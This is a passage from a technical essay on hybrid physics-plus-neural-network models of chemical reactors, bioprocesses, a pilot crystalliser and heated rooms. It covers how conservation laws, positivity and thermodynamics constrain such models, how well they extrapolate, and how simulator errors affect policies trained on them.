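The cap is tight here only because the plant already converts 80% of its feed. If the true constant were 0.01 per minute, the plant would make 0.18 moles of B per litre and the cap would still be 2.0, so the model could overstate output tenfold. A cap on the error also doesn't prevent a wrong choice of setting. Suppose a cooler setting yields 1.6 moles per litre in both the model and the plant, and heating to the new temperature costs as much as 0.2 moles per litre of B is worth. Net of that cost, the hot setting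 yields the equivalent of 1.7 in the hybrid but only 1.4 in the plant, so the hybrid wrongly favours it over the cooler setting.

An engineer who knows the reaction's approximate maximum speed can tighten the cap by limiting the network's output. With $k$ held to at most 0.6 per minute, the prediction can't exceed 1.71.

### Keeping concentrations from going negative

The cap of 2.0 holds only if the amount of A can't fall below zero, which the balances don't enforce. Suppose the network returns a rate of 0.23 moles per litre per minute even when the tank contains no A. The steady state then has 2.3 moles of B per litre and minus 0.3 of A. This is the impossible prediction again, and a check on the total would miss it because the two amounts still add up to exactly 2.0.

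According to *Finding complex balanced and detailed balanced realizations of chemical reaction networks* (2010), concentrations that start at zero or above stay there if and only if, whenever one reaches zero, its rate of change is zero or positive. The flow terms always satisfy this condition, because a tank without A has none to lose through the outlet. The reactions satisfy it if every reaction that uses up A stops when A runs out.

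Textbook rate laws do this automatically. As Fleming and Thiele (2011) explain in *Mass conserved elementary kinetics...*, the rate of an elementary reaction is a constant times the concentrations of its reactants, so it is zero when any of them is missing. The multiplicative hybrid gets this property from its textbook rate law, and an engineer without a rate law can supply just the factor:

$$r=C_A\cdot\ln\!\big(1+e^{N(C_A,T)}\big)$$

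The logarithm is the softplus function, which turns any number into a positive one. Fonseca and colleagues apply softplus or a similar function to the network's output where a process rate must not be negative. This stops a one-way reaction from running backwards, but without the factor $C_A$ the reaction could still consume A when none is present. A reaction between two substances needs a concentration factor for each.

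When both conditions hold and the weights in $w$ are all positive, no substance's concentration can exceed the total divided by that substance's weight. Fleming and Thiele call a stoichiometric matrix consistent when such positive weights exist, meaning that every substance can have a positive mass without any reaction creating or destroying mass. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can check a long list of reactions for consistency with little computation, which can catch some typing errors in $S$.

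The solver can still spoil the result. When the constructed tank is full of fresh feed, A falls at 0.8 moles per litre per minute, and an explicit Euler step longer than 2.5 minutes takes it below zero. If the network overstates $k$ at 1.9, the limit drops to 32 seconds. *Structure-Preserving Neural ODEs via Nonstandard Finite Difference Discretization* (2026) avoids this by building positivity into the time step. One simple scheme of this type uses the new concentration in the terms that remove A:

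$$C_A^{new}=\frac{C_A+hDC_{Af}}{1+h(D+k)}$$

Everything on the right-hand side is positive, so the result is positive for any step length $h$. The balance for B must use the same new value of $C_A$, or the total will drift. According to the paper, the usual alternatives, such as clipping negative values or projecting the state back after each step, correct errors only after they occur and can introduce bias or abrupt changes into the dynamics.

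### The direction of a reaction

A model can conserve atoms, keep every concentration positive and still break the second law of thermodynamics. Suppose three forms of one molecule convert in a ring, from A to B to C and back to A. The atoms balance and no concentration goes negative, but if the molecules kept cycling in that direction forever in a closed tank, the tank would be a perpetual motion machine. A network could accidentally learn a mass-balanced "perpetual reaction" like the one Fleming and Thiele put into a model of sugar breakdown as a mathematical stand-in for an outside energy supply.

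At fixed temperature and pressure, the second law requires each elementary reaction to run in the direction that lowers Gibbs energy, the part of a mixture's energy available to do work. The change in Gibbs energy per mole of reaction is:

$$\Delta G=RT\ln\frac{Q}{K}$$

For the reaction of A to B in an ideal mixture, $Q$ is the current ratio $C_B/C_A$, and the equilibrium constant $K$ is the same ratio at equilibrium. When $Q$ is below $K$, $\Delta G$ is negative and the reaction runs forwards. *Variational kinetics* (2026) states the rule that the net rate is zero at equilibrium and that the reaction otherwise runs down the gradient in chemical potential, the Gibbs energy that each substance contributes per mole.

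To build this into a hybrid, start from a relation in *Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics of Chemical Reaction Networks* (2016), where the forward rate $r_f$ and the backward rate $r_b$ satisfy $RT\ln(r_f/r_b)=-\Delta G$. Solving for $r_b$ gives $r_fQ/K$, so the net rate is:

$$r=r_f-r_b=r_f\Big(1-\frac{Q}{K}\Big)$$

This is called the De Donder relation. The network supplies only $r_f$, which is kept positive, so the bracket sets the direction of the reaction. Kircher, Döppel and Votsmeier (2024), in *Embedding Physics into Neural ODEs to learn Kinetics from Integral Reactors*, built such a model for a simulated reactor that removes carbon monoxide from hydrogen. They took $K$ from published thermodynamic tables and used a fixed stoichiometric matrix to convert the net rates into changes for each substance. Their model conserved mass exactly, whereas a conventional network trained on the same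 data did not.

The second law can further limit how much a policy can gain from a model error. If the constructed reaction were reversible with a $K$ of 9, the tank could never hold more than nine times as much B as A. The limit on B would then be 1.8 moles per litre instead of 2.0, so the model could not predict 1.9.

In *Mechanism discovery with thermodynamically consistent and atom conserving chemical reaction neural networks* (2025), Döppel, Bracconi and Maestri fitted models to 50 seconds of simulated data and ran them to 500 seconds. A model constrained only to conserve atoms kept its mass balance perfectly but had a relative error of 238%. Adding the De Donder relation cut the error to 0.17%. The test suits the method unusually well, because the model received the simulation's exact equilibrium constants, and a closed reactor eventually reaches equilibrium whatever its forward rates.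 A flow reactor far from equilibrium depends much more on the forward rate $r_f$, which the model still has to learn.

Applying the De Donder relation to each reaction can also rule out real behaviour when one column of $S$ stands for many reactions. Living cells routinely drive some reactions uphill in Gibbs energy by coupling them to the breakdown of sugar. *Information Thermodynamics for Deterministic Chemical Reaction Networks* (2022) describes molecules that switch between two forms under light, where the net rate and its driving force can have opposite signs. The second law requires only that the total entropy production not be negative. *Information Geometric Inequalities of Chemical Thermodynamics* (2020) writes this total as the sum, over all reactions, of each reaction's rate times its driving force.

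### Heat

The cancellation also works for energy. The reaction rate appears in both the mass balance and the energy balance of the cooled reactor described at the start, so a suitable sum of concentration and temperature removes it. Let $\beta=-\Delta H_R/(\rho C_p)$, which is the warming caused by one mole per litre of A reacting. Then:

$$\frac{d(T+\beta C_A)}{dt}=D\big(T_f+\beta C_{Af}-T-\beta C_A\big)+\frac{UA}{\rho C_pV}(T_c-T)$$

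If complete reaction would warm the feed by 25 kelvin and there is no heat exchange, the simulated tank cannot settle more than 25 kelvin above the feed temperature as long as $C_A$ stays positive. This holds however high a reaction rate the network predicts. A surrogate has no such limit, but the hybrid's limit is only as accurate as the engineer's value for the heat of reaction.

The energy balance holds whichever way heat flows between the tank and the coolant, because one loses what the other gains. If a network computes the heat-transfer coefficient $UA$ and returns a negative number, coolant at 300 kelvin will warm a tank at 330 kelvin, and a policy could learn to heat the reactor with cold water. A softplus on the network's output prevents this by keeping $UA$ positive. If the network predicts the heat flow directly, multiplying a positive output by $(T_c-T)$ has the same effect. The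 invariant compiler of Yu and colleagues uses a matrix version of this idea for systems with friction or other losses. It writes the matrix that governs the losses as $LL^\top$, which can't add energy whatever entries the network gives $L$.

A model can predict the correct sign of an effect and still get its size wrong. For example, a model that returns twice the true $UA$ obeys every law above but overestimates the plant's cooling, so a policy trained on it may run the reactor close to thermal runaway.

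### Corrections that break the balance

The separate corrections in a parallel hybrid have none of these guarantees. *Modelling Chemical Reaction Networks using Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2025) adds a network's output to the theoretical equations in much the same way, with one term for each measured substance. This suits the paper's purpose of checking a theory, because the corrections show where the theory disagrees with the data. It is riskier in a training environment, where a correction can create material.

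Suppose the physical part of a model of the constructed reactor predicts 0.5 moles per litre of A and 1.5 of B, and the network corrects these by $-0.1$ and $+0.2$. The result is 0.4 and 1.7, and 0.1 moles per litre have come from nowhere. Projection repairs this by moving the prediction $\hat y$ to the nearest point $y$ where the total has its correct value $b$:

$$y=\hat y-w\,\frac{w^\top\hat y-b}{w^\top w}$$

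Here both weights are 1 and the excess is 0.1, so each concentration falls by 0.05, to 0.35 and 1.65. When several totals must hold, a matrix replaces $w$. *PL-KKT-hPINN* (2026) explains how two fixed layers at the end of a network can do this calculation, and extends the method to nonlinear constraints by approximating them in linear pieces. In a flow reactor, a richer feed raises the total gradually, so $b$ has to follow the total's balance equation.

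The timing of the projection matters. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Linear Equality Constraints* (2024) sharply distinguishes projecting a finished network's predictions from projecting throughout training, where the fit takes the projection into account. With projection during training, surrogates of a chemical plant kept the mass-balance error around $10^{-7}$. For constraints that are linear in the outputs, as balances usually are, *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) also uses an exact formula, which avoids an iterative solver and suits a simulator that must take millions of steps.

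If the true state satisfies the constraint, projection can't increase the prediction's overall distance from that state, but it can make individual values less accurate. The true values in the example are 0.4 and 1.6, so projection improved the prediction of B but made a correct prediction of A wrong. The formula divides the excess according to $w$, regardless of which concentration was wrong.

Projection onto the total doesn't keep concentrations positive. A raw prediction of no A and 2.1 moles of B becomes $-0.05$ moles of A and 2.05 of B, which is more B than the feed could make. Adding inequality constraints that keep both amounts nonnegative prevents this. But if the network's prediction is badly wrong outside its training data, projection still moves it to the nearest allowed state. That state may be complete conversion, which a policy rewarded for B would be trained to reach.

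### Hard and soft constraints

Projection and fixed stoichiometry impose hard constraints. The soft alternative is the penalty used in physics-informed networks, which Hao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Physics-Informed Machine Learning*, class as a regularisation term. A little algebra shows why a penalty doesn't usually reach zero. Suppose a noisy measurement breaks a balance by $e$, and the model's prediction breaks it by $v$. Minimising $(v-e)^2+\lambda v^2$ gives:

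$$v=\frac{e}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda$ at 10, one eleventh of the violation remains. A larger $\lambda$ reduces the violation further but gives less weight to fitting the data. In a simulated network of nitrogen-oxide reactions, Yu and colleagues found that a penalty left about 100 times as much error in the element totals as a hard constraint did.

The effect of a small violation depends on the vessel. Suppose a surrogate creates 0.001 moles per litre of material every minute. In the constructed flow reactor, the outflow carries the excess away and the total settles only $0.001/0.1=0.01$ moles per litre too high. In a closed batch reactor nothing leaves, so the excess reaches 0.06 after an hour and 1.44 after a day. Hard constraints are therefore more useful for batch processes.

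A more serious weakness of penalties for reinforcement learning is that the policy can learn to reach states where the penalty was never applied during model training and a large violation of the physical equations increases the reward. A hard constraint prevents this because it holds in every state.

Soft constraints have an advantage when the law is only approximately true of the plant. If some of the product evaporates through a vent that the model omits, the measured total will be lower than the mass balance predicts. A penalty lets the model partly fit these measurements, while a hard constraint forces it to count the lost material as still in the tank.

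### When the built-in physics is wrong

The structure of a hybrid model removes exploits like the 2.3 moles of B and limits ones like the 1.9, but it can also introduce new ones. In their review, Schweidtmann and colleagues distinguish "structuring knowledge", such as the stoichiometric matrix, from knowledge of how particular variables relate, such as a rate formula. They warn that an error in either biases the model and limits how well it can perform.

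The constructed reactor shows how this happens if a side reaction turns B into a waste product C, at a rate of 0.1 per minute times the amount of B. The plant then settles at 0.4 moles per litre of A, 0.8 of B and 0.8 of C. An engineer who doesn't know about C builds the same hybrid as before. Even if its network has learned the first reaction perfectly, the hybrid predicts 1.6 moles per litre of B, twice the true amount. No physical check on the model's output would find the error, because the balance still closes (A and B add up to 2.0), the concentrations are positive, and the reaction runs in the right direction.

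Whether the data give the error away depends on what the plant measures:

| Measured | What the hybrid predicts | Plant | Visible in the fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | A 0.4, B 1.6 | A 0.4, B 0.8 | No |
| B only | A 1.2, B 0.8 | A 0.4, B 0.8 | No |
| A and B | A 0.8, B 1.2 | A 0.4, B 0.8 | Yes |

The middle case is the most dangerous for a policy that controls the flow. To match the measured B at a residence time of 10 minutes, the network learns a rate constant of 0.067 per minute instead of 0.4. If it uses the same constant at other flows, the hybrid predicts that slowing the feed to a residence time of 40 minutes will raise B from 0.8 to 1.45. In the plant, B falls to 0.38 because most of it turns into waste in the extra time. The policy would keep slowing the feed because B always rises with residence time in the model, whereas in the plant it peaks at 5 minutes.

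When the plant measures both A and B, no rate can fit both. The balance for A requires 0.16 moles per litre per minute and the balance for B requires 0.08, so a least-squares fit with equal weights gives 0.12 and gets both concentrations wrong by 0.4. A surrogate without balances could fit both measurements exactly. Here the balances make the hybrid worse than the surrogate, but the poor fit is a useful warning, as is the measured total of A and B, which is only 1.2.

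The engineer can fix this by adding to $S$ a row for C and a column for the side reaction, and letting a network learn that reaction's rate. The engineer doesn't have to identify C, since "whatever B turns into" is enough for the balance. The hybrid can then fit both measurements, and any remaining error is in a rate that further data can correct. A larger network for the first reaction would not have helped, because converting A into B at any rate cannot reduce the total material in A and B.

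## How hybrid models predict outside their data

A hybrid model's balances hold in states the plant has never visited, provided the engineer wrote them correctly. Its learned component is fitted to data and has no guarantee of accuracy outside the range of that data. A hybrid model may still extrapolate better than a purely data-driven one, because the plant can often enter a new state while the inputs to the learned component stay within the range it was fitted on.

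### New plant states, familiar network inputs

Suppose the constructed reactor runs at constant temperature, so that the network computes the reaction rate from $C_A$ alone. In the logs, the feed always contained 2 moles of A per litre, while the dilution rate $D$ varied between 0.05 and 0.15 per minute. With a true rate constant of 0.4 per minute, the tank settled between 0.22 and 0.55 moles of A per litre. A policy then raises $D$ to 0.2 per minute when the feed has weakened to 1.5 moles per litre. Neither value is in the logs, so a surrogate that takes the flow and the feed as inputs has to extrapolate in both. In the hybrid, the balance accounts for the new flow and feed exactly, and the tank settles at 0.5 moles of A per litre, which is within the range of the network's data.

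If the feed had stayed at 2 moles per litre, the tank would have settled at 0.67, which is outside the logged range. The network would then be extrapolating too, but in only one variable.

Van Can, Hellinga and colleagues (1996), in *Strategy for dynamic process modeling based on neural networks in macroscopic balances*, stated the principle that the fitting data have to cover only the range of the terms the engineer doesn't know accurately. They tried it on a real pressure vessel. Their serial hybrid did better than a black-box model, which needed much more data, and better than a parallel hybrid, which extrapolated poorly. Poor extrapolation is expected in a parallel hybrid because a network that corrects the whole prediction usually needs data from every region where the plant operates. Schweidtmann and colleagues suggest giving such a network only a few well-chosen inputs, which makes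 it less likely to have to extrapolate beyond its data.

A network with fewer inputs needs less training data. The network in the cooled reactor has two, $C_A$ and $T$. A surrogate needs those two plus the flow, the feed concentration, the feed temperature and the coolant temperature. Covering every combination of five levels takes 25 data points with two inputs and 15,625 with six. Networks interpolate, so in practice they need far fewer points, but Schweidtmann and colleagues note that the amount of data a purely data-driven model needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Plant logs are also likely to contain little variation in some of the six inputs.

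A known formula can help a hybrid model predict outside its data, whether it is applied before or after the network. If the formula multiplies the network's output, the variable in the formula can go far outside the data, as long as the mechanism that the formula describes still governs the plant. If the formula combines several variables into one before the network, only the combined value has to stay within the range of the data. For example, a network that receives the residence time $V/q$ instead of the volume $V$ and the flow $q$ can handle a fuller tank with a faster flow, as long as $V/q$ stays within that range.

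A model also extrapolates when familiar settings change faster than they did in its data. Van Can and colleagues (1999), in *An efficient model development strategy for bioprocesses based on neural networks*, call this frequency extrapolation. They modelled an enzyme reaction that converts penicillin G at temperatures from 298 to 335 kelvin, and fitted their models only to batches run at a constant temperature. The serial hybrid still predicted batches in which the temperature varied. A black-box model was unreliable for those batches, and a more mechanistic model became reliable only after they added more knowledge to it. Frequency extrapolation matters especially for reinforcement learning because operators tend to hold a setting for hours, while a policy may change it at every step.

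The design of those experiments probably helped, because each batch starts rich in penicillin and ends depleted, covering a wide range of concentrations at its own temperature. A few batches at different temperatures therefore cover most combinations of temperature and concentration. *Understanding and applying the extrapolation properties of serial gray‐box models* (Van Can, Te Braake and colleagues, 1998), an earlier study of how pH affects the same conversion, traced different types of extrapolation to different parts of the model. An engineer can do the same for any serial hybrid by checking which terms a new condition affects and whether those terms are known or learned.

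### When the network has to extrapolate

A policy that raises the temperature past the logged range gives the network an input outside its training data. Suppose the logs of the cooled reactor run from 320 to 335 kelvin, the true rate follows the Arrhenius law with $E_A/R$ at 8,750 kelvin, and the policy takes the tank to 345 kelvin. The true rate constant is then 2.13 times its value at 335 kelvin. A network made of tanh units levels off somewhere beyond its data. If it levels off right at 335 kelvin, its rate constant doesn't rise at all, and the simulated tank releases heat at less than half the real rate at temperatures where a runaway may start. A network made of rectified linear units eventually continues in a straight line. If it keeps the slope it had at 335 kelvin, its rate constant rises to 1.78 times its value there, which is still too low.

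Keeping the textbook factor in the rate law makes predictions outside the data considerably more accurate. If the engineer's value for the activation energy is 10% too high, the network corrects for this within the data. If its correction then stays constant above 335 kelvin, the predicted rate at 345 kelvin is only about 8% too high. This improvement comes from the formula, so it disappears if the mechanism changes, for instance if a second reaction starts at 340 kelvin.

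Checking each input's range separately can also miss extrapolation to new combinations of inputs. In a reactor running steadily, a hotter tank usually contains less A because more of it has reacted. The logs then cover hot tanks with little A and cooler tanks with more, but hardly any that are both hot and rich in A. A policy that quickly heats a cool tank rich in A will reach that combination, where the network has little or no training data, even though the temperature and concentration may each be within their logged ranges.

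Even within the data, a model can match the measured concentrations with the wrong rates. In *A Data-Efficient Symbolic Regression Framework for Automated Interpretable Bioprocess Modelling*, Riezzo, Rogers and colleagues (2026) simulated three yeast fermentations and tried to recover two terms in the growth equations using symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. When they judged candidate formulas by the resulting concentrations, the best model had an average error of 8.9%, but its formulas had the wrong structure and its two terms changed over time in the wrong way. When they instead estimated the two terms at each time first and then fitted formulas to those estimates, the concentration error fell to 3.5% and they recovered both true formulas, one of them only after several rounds of corrections. The simulated data had no measurement noise, which greatly helps a method that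 works with rates. The study didn't test extrapolation, but two formulas that agree on the fitted runs can differ widely outside them, where only the true one has a physical reason to hold.

### Evidence from cell cultures

Many of the direct comparisons come from cell cultures, where biologists know only part of what happens inside the cell and where data are expensive. Schweidtmann and colleagues put the cost of a 250-millilitre run with mammalian cells at several hundred dollars.

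Narayanan, Sokolov and colleagues (2019), in *A new generation of predictive models*, used data from 3.5-litre cultures of mammalian cells that make a therapeutic protein. Their hybrid had a mass balance for each substance, with a neural network supplying the rates per cell. In the usual form of such a balance, for a substance with concentration $c$ in the vessel and $c_F$ in the feed:

$$\frac{dc}{dt}=q\,X_v+D(c_F-c)$$

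Here $X_v$ is the density of living cells, $D$ is again the dilution rate, and $q$, which comes from the network, is the amount each cell makes or uses up per hour. The hybrid predicted the course of a batch from its starting and operating conditions more accurately than models based on partial least squares, a form of linear regression suited to many correlated variables.

In *HyBrid Models*, a conference abstract by the same four researchers, the hybrid's typical error for the product was 48 milligrams per litre, compared with about 30 for the laboratory measurement itself. For living cells it was 0.57 million per millilitre, compared with a measurement error of about 0.5 million. Feeding began on day 3, and the hybrid correctly predicted that glucose would fall continuously through each day, while the regression models couldn't represent the feeding in a physically sensible way. The hybrid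 can directly account for changes in the amount or days of feeding because the feed is a term in the balance. The abstract also claims accurate predictions outside the observed conditions but doesn't include those results.

A later study, *Hybrid Models Based on Machine Learning* (Narayanan, Luna and colleagues, 2022), tested extrapolation more directly, using a family of cell-culture models with increasing amounts of process knowledge. A review, *Hybrid Modeling for On-Line Fermentation Optimization and Scale-Up* (Albino and colleagues, 2024), describes seven models: a data-driven one, a mechanistic one and five hybrids between them. The hybrids added, in order, the rate at which each substance accumulates, mass balances, rates per cell, separate growth and death rates, and kinetic formulas. The data-driven model used partial least squares because it had outperformed the alternatives tried,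 including neural networks.

The first test was interpolation, with conditions like those in the training data. The mechanistic model needed only 10 training runs but had the highest error, while the data-driven model needed 50. Albino told GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, that the hybrids that stopped at accumulation rates, mass balances or rates per cell needed about 30. The two hybrids with more biology built in also needed 50. Albino and colleagues explain that the networks in those two had more outputs and therefore more parameters to fit.

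The second test used feed profiles absent from the training data. The data-driven model did poorly even with 50 runs. The hybrid with accumulation rates was considerably better but still unsatisfactory. The hybrid with rates per cell was the most accurate of the seven models and needed the least data of the five hybrids. With 30 runs, it was the only model to beat the mechanistic one. In this study, most of the benefit outside the data came from including mechanistic equations at all, and a hybrid improved on a purely mechanistic model only when the right part of it was learned.

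Rates per cell may have worked so well because the balance already multiplies them by the number of cells, and twice as many cells consume roughly twice as much glucose. A new feed profile may produce a denser culture than any in the data, but the conditions each cell experiences may still resemble those in the data. Narayanan and colleagues also found that hybrids with mass balances transferred better between modes of operation. This fits the same explanation, because a new mode changes the flows into and out of the vessel more than it changes the cells.

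Adding knowledge stops helping when some of it is wrong. Narayanan and colleagues attribute the mechanistic model's poor accuracy to excessive knowledge that biased it. Albino and colleagues describe a similar result from Rogers and others, who fitted three hybrids to fermentations in 1-litre reactors and used them to predict 5-litre fermentations with a temperature change absent from the training data. The hybrid with an intermediate amount of kinetic knowledge predicted best, while the one with the most gave more confident but less accurate predictions. However, *Hybrid Models Based on Machine Learning* (2021), a chromatography study that shares its main title with the cell-culture paper, reports that its hybrid variants performed about equally well in general use.

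### A hybrid with too many inputs

A serial structure doesn't guarantee that the network has fewer inputs than a surrogate. In *Comparison of mechanistic and hybrid modeling approaches*, Bayer, Duerkop and colleagues used 33 shake-flask cultures of antibody-producing hamster cells. The cultures differed in the feed's glucose and glutamine concentrations, the feed rate and the day feeding started. The researchers fitted a mechanistic model and a serial hybrid to four selections of these runs and compared their predictions over the whole range of conditions.

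The first selection contained the four earliest runs, which all used the same glucose concentration in the feed. The hybrid model fitted to them predicted glucose badly, with an $R^2$ of 0.40, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than the average of the measurements. The researchers then chose four other runs that covered the full range of every setting. Fitting the hybrid model to these runs raised $R^2$ to 0.80 for glucose and from 0.50 to 0.97 for the antibody. Using all 33 runs raised $R^2$ for glucose only to 0.87.

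The model failed with the first four runs even though its balance contains the feed glucose as a known term. The network also received the feed glucose as an input, along with the other three settings and the previous values of all seven outputs, for a total of 11 inputs, as many as a surrogate might have. Since the feed glucose never varied in those runs, the fit couldn't determine how the rates should respond to it. Removing it from the network's inputs would probably have helped, though perhaps not enough, because a richer feed also changes the glucose level around the cells, which is another input.

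The second set of four runs shows the value of good data more than the ability to extrapolate. These runs, which the researchers picked from the full set of 33, reached the extremes of every setting, so most of the remaining runs fell between them. The hybrid was more accurate than the mechanistic model on all four selections, but it also depended more on which runs it was trained on. The comparison did not include a purely data-driven model. Two of the four researchers work for Novasign, which supplies the hybrid-modelling software they used.

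Better coverage doesn't always require many large-scale experiments. Albino and colleagues describe an earlier hybrid model whose developers fitted it to cultures in 300-millilitre flasks, then recalibrated it with only three batches in a 15-litre reactor. Although trained only on runs with constant conditions, the model accurately predicted 15-litre runs in which temperature and feed concentration changed partway through. This is another example of frequency extrapolation, in a more complicated process than the penicillin reaction.

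### Holding out whole batches

To measure extrapolation, engineers have to choose carefully which data to hold out of the fit. Holding out individual readings at random is a weak test for a batch process. If the model was fitted to the temperatures at 40 and 42 minutes, it can predict the temperature at 41 minutes by interpolating, even if it represents the process poorly. Holding out an entire batch is a harder test, because the model has to predict the whole run from its starting conditions.

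Testing a hybrid model on a held-out batch gives a biased estimate of its error if that batch also influences the choice of model. If an engineer compares 50 network designs on one held-out batch and reports the lowest error, some designs will predict that batch well by luck, and the comparison favours them. The same selection effect inflates the score of the best of 1,000 policies compared in an imperfect model.

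Villumsen, Huusom and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Extrapolation of Modular Hybrid Process Models for Pilot-Scale Batch Separation Processes*, avoid this with nested batchwise validation. They set aside one of seven batches as the test batch. They then take each of the other six in turn as a validation batch, fit the candidate models to the remaining five, and choose the design with the lowest average validation error. They refit that design to all six batches and use it to predict the test batch, which played no part in fitting or selection. They do this seven times, so that every batch is the test batch once.

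### Seven crystalliser batches

Their process is a pilot-scale crystalliser at the Technical University of Denmark, in which steam heats 150 to 200 kilograms of citric acid solution under vacuum. Water evaporates until the acid crystallises, 45 to 90 minutes after the first sample. Operators adjust the steam, vacuum and stirring as they go, because the tank can foam over, so no two batches are alike. The mechanistic model has a formula for the evaporation rate and another for the heat input:

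$$r_{\text{evap}}=k_{\text{evap}}\big(p_{\text{sat}}(T)\,x_w-p_{\text{vessel}}\big)\qquad\quad Q_{\text{in}}=UA\,(T_{\text{steam}}-T)$$

Water evaporates faster the more its vapour pressure exceeds the pressure in the vessel. This vapour pressure equals the vapour pressure of pure water, $p_{\text{sat}}$, times the fraction of the solution's molecules that are water, $x_w$. The temperature balance combines the two formulas because steam adds heat and evaporation removes it.

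Villumsen and colleagues then let data into this model in several ways. One version multiplied each formula by a linear function of temperature and water fraction, and another multiplied them by a neural network with the same inputs. A third replaced both formulas entirely with networks, which also received the steam and vessel pressures. A fourth kept the formulas but replaced two physical curves inside them with polynomials: the vapour pressure of water at each temperature, and the steam temperature at each steam pressure. The loss combines the errors in temperature and mass, each divided by a typical value, and the table gives it in hundredths:

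| Model | Training loss | Test loss (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 2.77 | 3.32 ± 1.01 |
| Linear correction | 1.85 | 1.88 ± 0.61 |
| Neural correction | 1.79 | 2.27 ± 1.96 |
| Full neural terms | 1.20 | 2.91 ± 2.77 |
| Learned physical curves | 2.33 | 13.4 ± 2.49 |

If all the error were in temperature, a loss of 1.88 would correspond to an error of about 1.3 °C, and a loss of 13.4 to about 9.4 °C. The full neural terms fitted the training batches best by a wide margin, but their loss more than doubled on new batches. The linear correction did about as well on new batches as on the training batches.

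The model with learned physical curves had by far the highest loss, four times that of the mechanistic model it was meant to improve. Each of its polynomials had a single input, so by the input-dimension argument alone it should have done well. The problem seems to be the vapour-pressure curve's place in the evaporation formula. Villumsen and colleagues point out that nonlinear relationships can amplify a small error in the fit, and subtracting the vessel pressure from $p_{\text{sat}}\,x_w$ would amplify it too. At 70 °C and 80% acid by weight, roughly where crystals form, $p_{\text{sat}}\,x_w$ is about 0.23 bar and the vessel pressure is 0.15 bar. A 5% error in the vapour pressure therefore causes an error of about 15% in the evaporation rate. When the team learned only the heat input and kept the mechanistic evaporation formula, the error was similar to that of the neural corrections.

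More detailed physics didn't help either. A mechanistic version that used published vapour-pressure data for citric acid solutions and corrected for water retained by the acid had a training loss of 4.82 and a test loss of 3.42. The simpler version, which used the vapour pressure of pure water, had lower training and test losses.

The averages over the seven batches have rough standard errors (the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt7$) of 0.2 for the linear correction, 0.7 for the neural correction and 1.0 for the full neural terms. The linear correction is clearly better than the mechanistic model, and the full neural terms are clearly worse than everything else. But the gap between the linear and neural corrections is only 0.39, well within the uncertainty. The standard errors are also probably too small, because any two of the seven fits share five of their six training batches.

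The difference in spread may matter more for a training environment than the difference in averages. An average of 2.27 with a standard deviation of 1.96 could mean, for example, six batches with a loss of about 1.5 and one with 6.7. In that case the neural correction would usually be better than the linear one but occasionally far worse. An operator might accept this, but training a policy on the model could push the policy toward the conditions of the bad batch if the model's error there raised the return.

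The more accurate trajectories brought only a modest practical gain. Villumsen and colleagues used the models to predict when crystals would form, which happens once the acid concentration exceeds saturation by some margin. They estimated this margin from the training batches, where it averaged 3.8 percentage points. The typical error was 6.7 minutes with the linear correction and 8.6 minutes with the mechanistic model. The corrected model was within 10 minutes for six of the seven batches. The seventh crystallised late, at a lower temperature than the others, which suggests that the margin isn't constant and that an estimate of it can fail outside the temperature range it was fitted to.

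All five models in the table use the same balances. Villumsen and colleagues describe the version with full neural terms as fully data-driven, but it is still a hybrid in the sense used here, because its networks only supply terms in the balances. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether hybrids extrapolate better than surrogates. It shows that hybrids of one plant, fitted to the same seven batches, can differ sevenfold in their error on new batches. The claim that hybrids extrapolate better is too general unless it specifies which term is learned from data, how sensitive the prediction is to that term, and how flexible the learned function is.

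The linear correction's success may also be specific to this crystalliser. Its success suggests that the mechanistic model was nearly right and that the model's error changed gradually with temperature and concentration. A linear correction would do worse where the missing effect is strongly nonlinear, as with the reaction rate at 345 kelvin. If extrapolated far enough, a linear factor can even become negative, which would make the simulated vessel condense water when it should evaporate it.

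Holding out one batch at a time probably tests the model less severely than a policy will. All seven batches came from the same crystalliser and followed the same basic procedure, so a held-out batch may resemble some of the others. A stricter test holds out a whole regime, as Narayanan and colleagues did with their new feed profiles. For the crystalliser, an engineer could fit the model without the two hottest batches and then predict them. The held-out batches are best chosen by the variable that the reward most encourages the policy to push. The error should be reported for each of them separately, since an average can hide a large error that the policy would exploit. With so few batches, though, holding out the two hottest leaves only five for fitting and removes the data that the final model needs most. The engineer would have to refit the model to all seven before training a policy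 on it, and that final version would have no independent test at high temperatures.

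## Whether the model responds correctly to control actions

Testing a model on whole held-out batches shows how well it predicts the plant under the actions its operators chose. A policy will choose different actions, so training also depends on the model's control response, which is how its output changes when the controlled input changes. A model can predict recorded data well and still get this response badly wrong.

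The clearest measurements come from the heating and cooling of buildings. Unlike a chemical plant, a building has no reactions to control, its temperature changes slowly, and a control mistake usually reduces comfort and wastes energy rather than causing a runaway reaction. But a thermostat and a reactor's temperature controller produce the same kind of records, because both act in response to conditions.

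### How a model can fit the data without the heating

Take a constructed room that full heating power warms by 0.5 °C an hour. It loses 0.01 °C an hour for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside. With $u$ for the heating as a fraction of full power, the change in temperature per hour is:

$$\Delta T=0.5\,u-0.01\,(T-T_{\text{out}})$$

A perfect thermostat holds the room at 22 °C. It runs the heating at 20% when the outside temperature is 12 °C and at 50% when it is −3 °C, so the two terms on the right always cancel. Now multiply the right-hand side by any number $\theta$:

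$$\Delta T=\theta\,\big[0.5\,u-0.01\,(T-T_{\text{out}})\big]$$

The bracketed term is zero throughout the logs, so every value of $\theta$ fits them perfectly, and more data of the same kind cannot identify the true value, which is 1. With $\theta$ at 0, the model predicts 22 °C whatever the heating does, and with $\theta$ at −1, it predicts that heating cools the room.

Real thermostats let the temperature vary slightly, and those small deviations contain some information about $\theta$. But a model with the wrong $\theta$ is only slightly less accurate, and a flexible network may fit the records nearly as well using the weather and the time of day.

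A policy trained on a model with $\theta$ at 0 would fail quickly. Heating uses energy in the model but has no effect, so the policy learns to leave it off, and the real room starts to cool by 0.25 °C an hour when it is −3 °C outside. A value of 0.5 is harder to spot because it describes a room with twice the heat capacity, which is physically possible but wrong for this room.

A reactor's logs have the same weakness if its controller cools harder whenever the feed is richer. Operators' habits and changes in production load add further correlations between the control action and other variables.

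### A network that never receives the heating power

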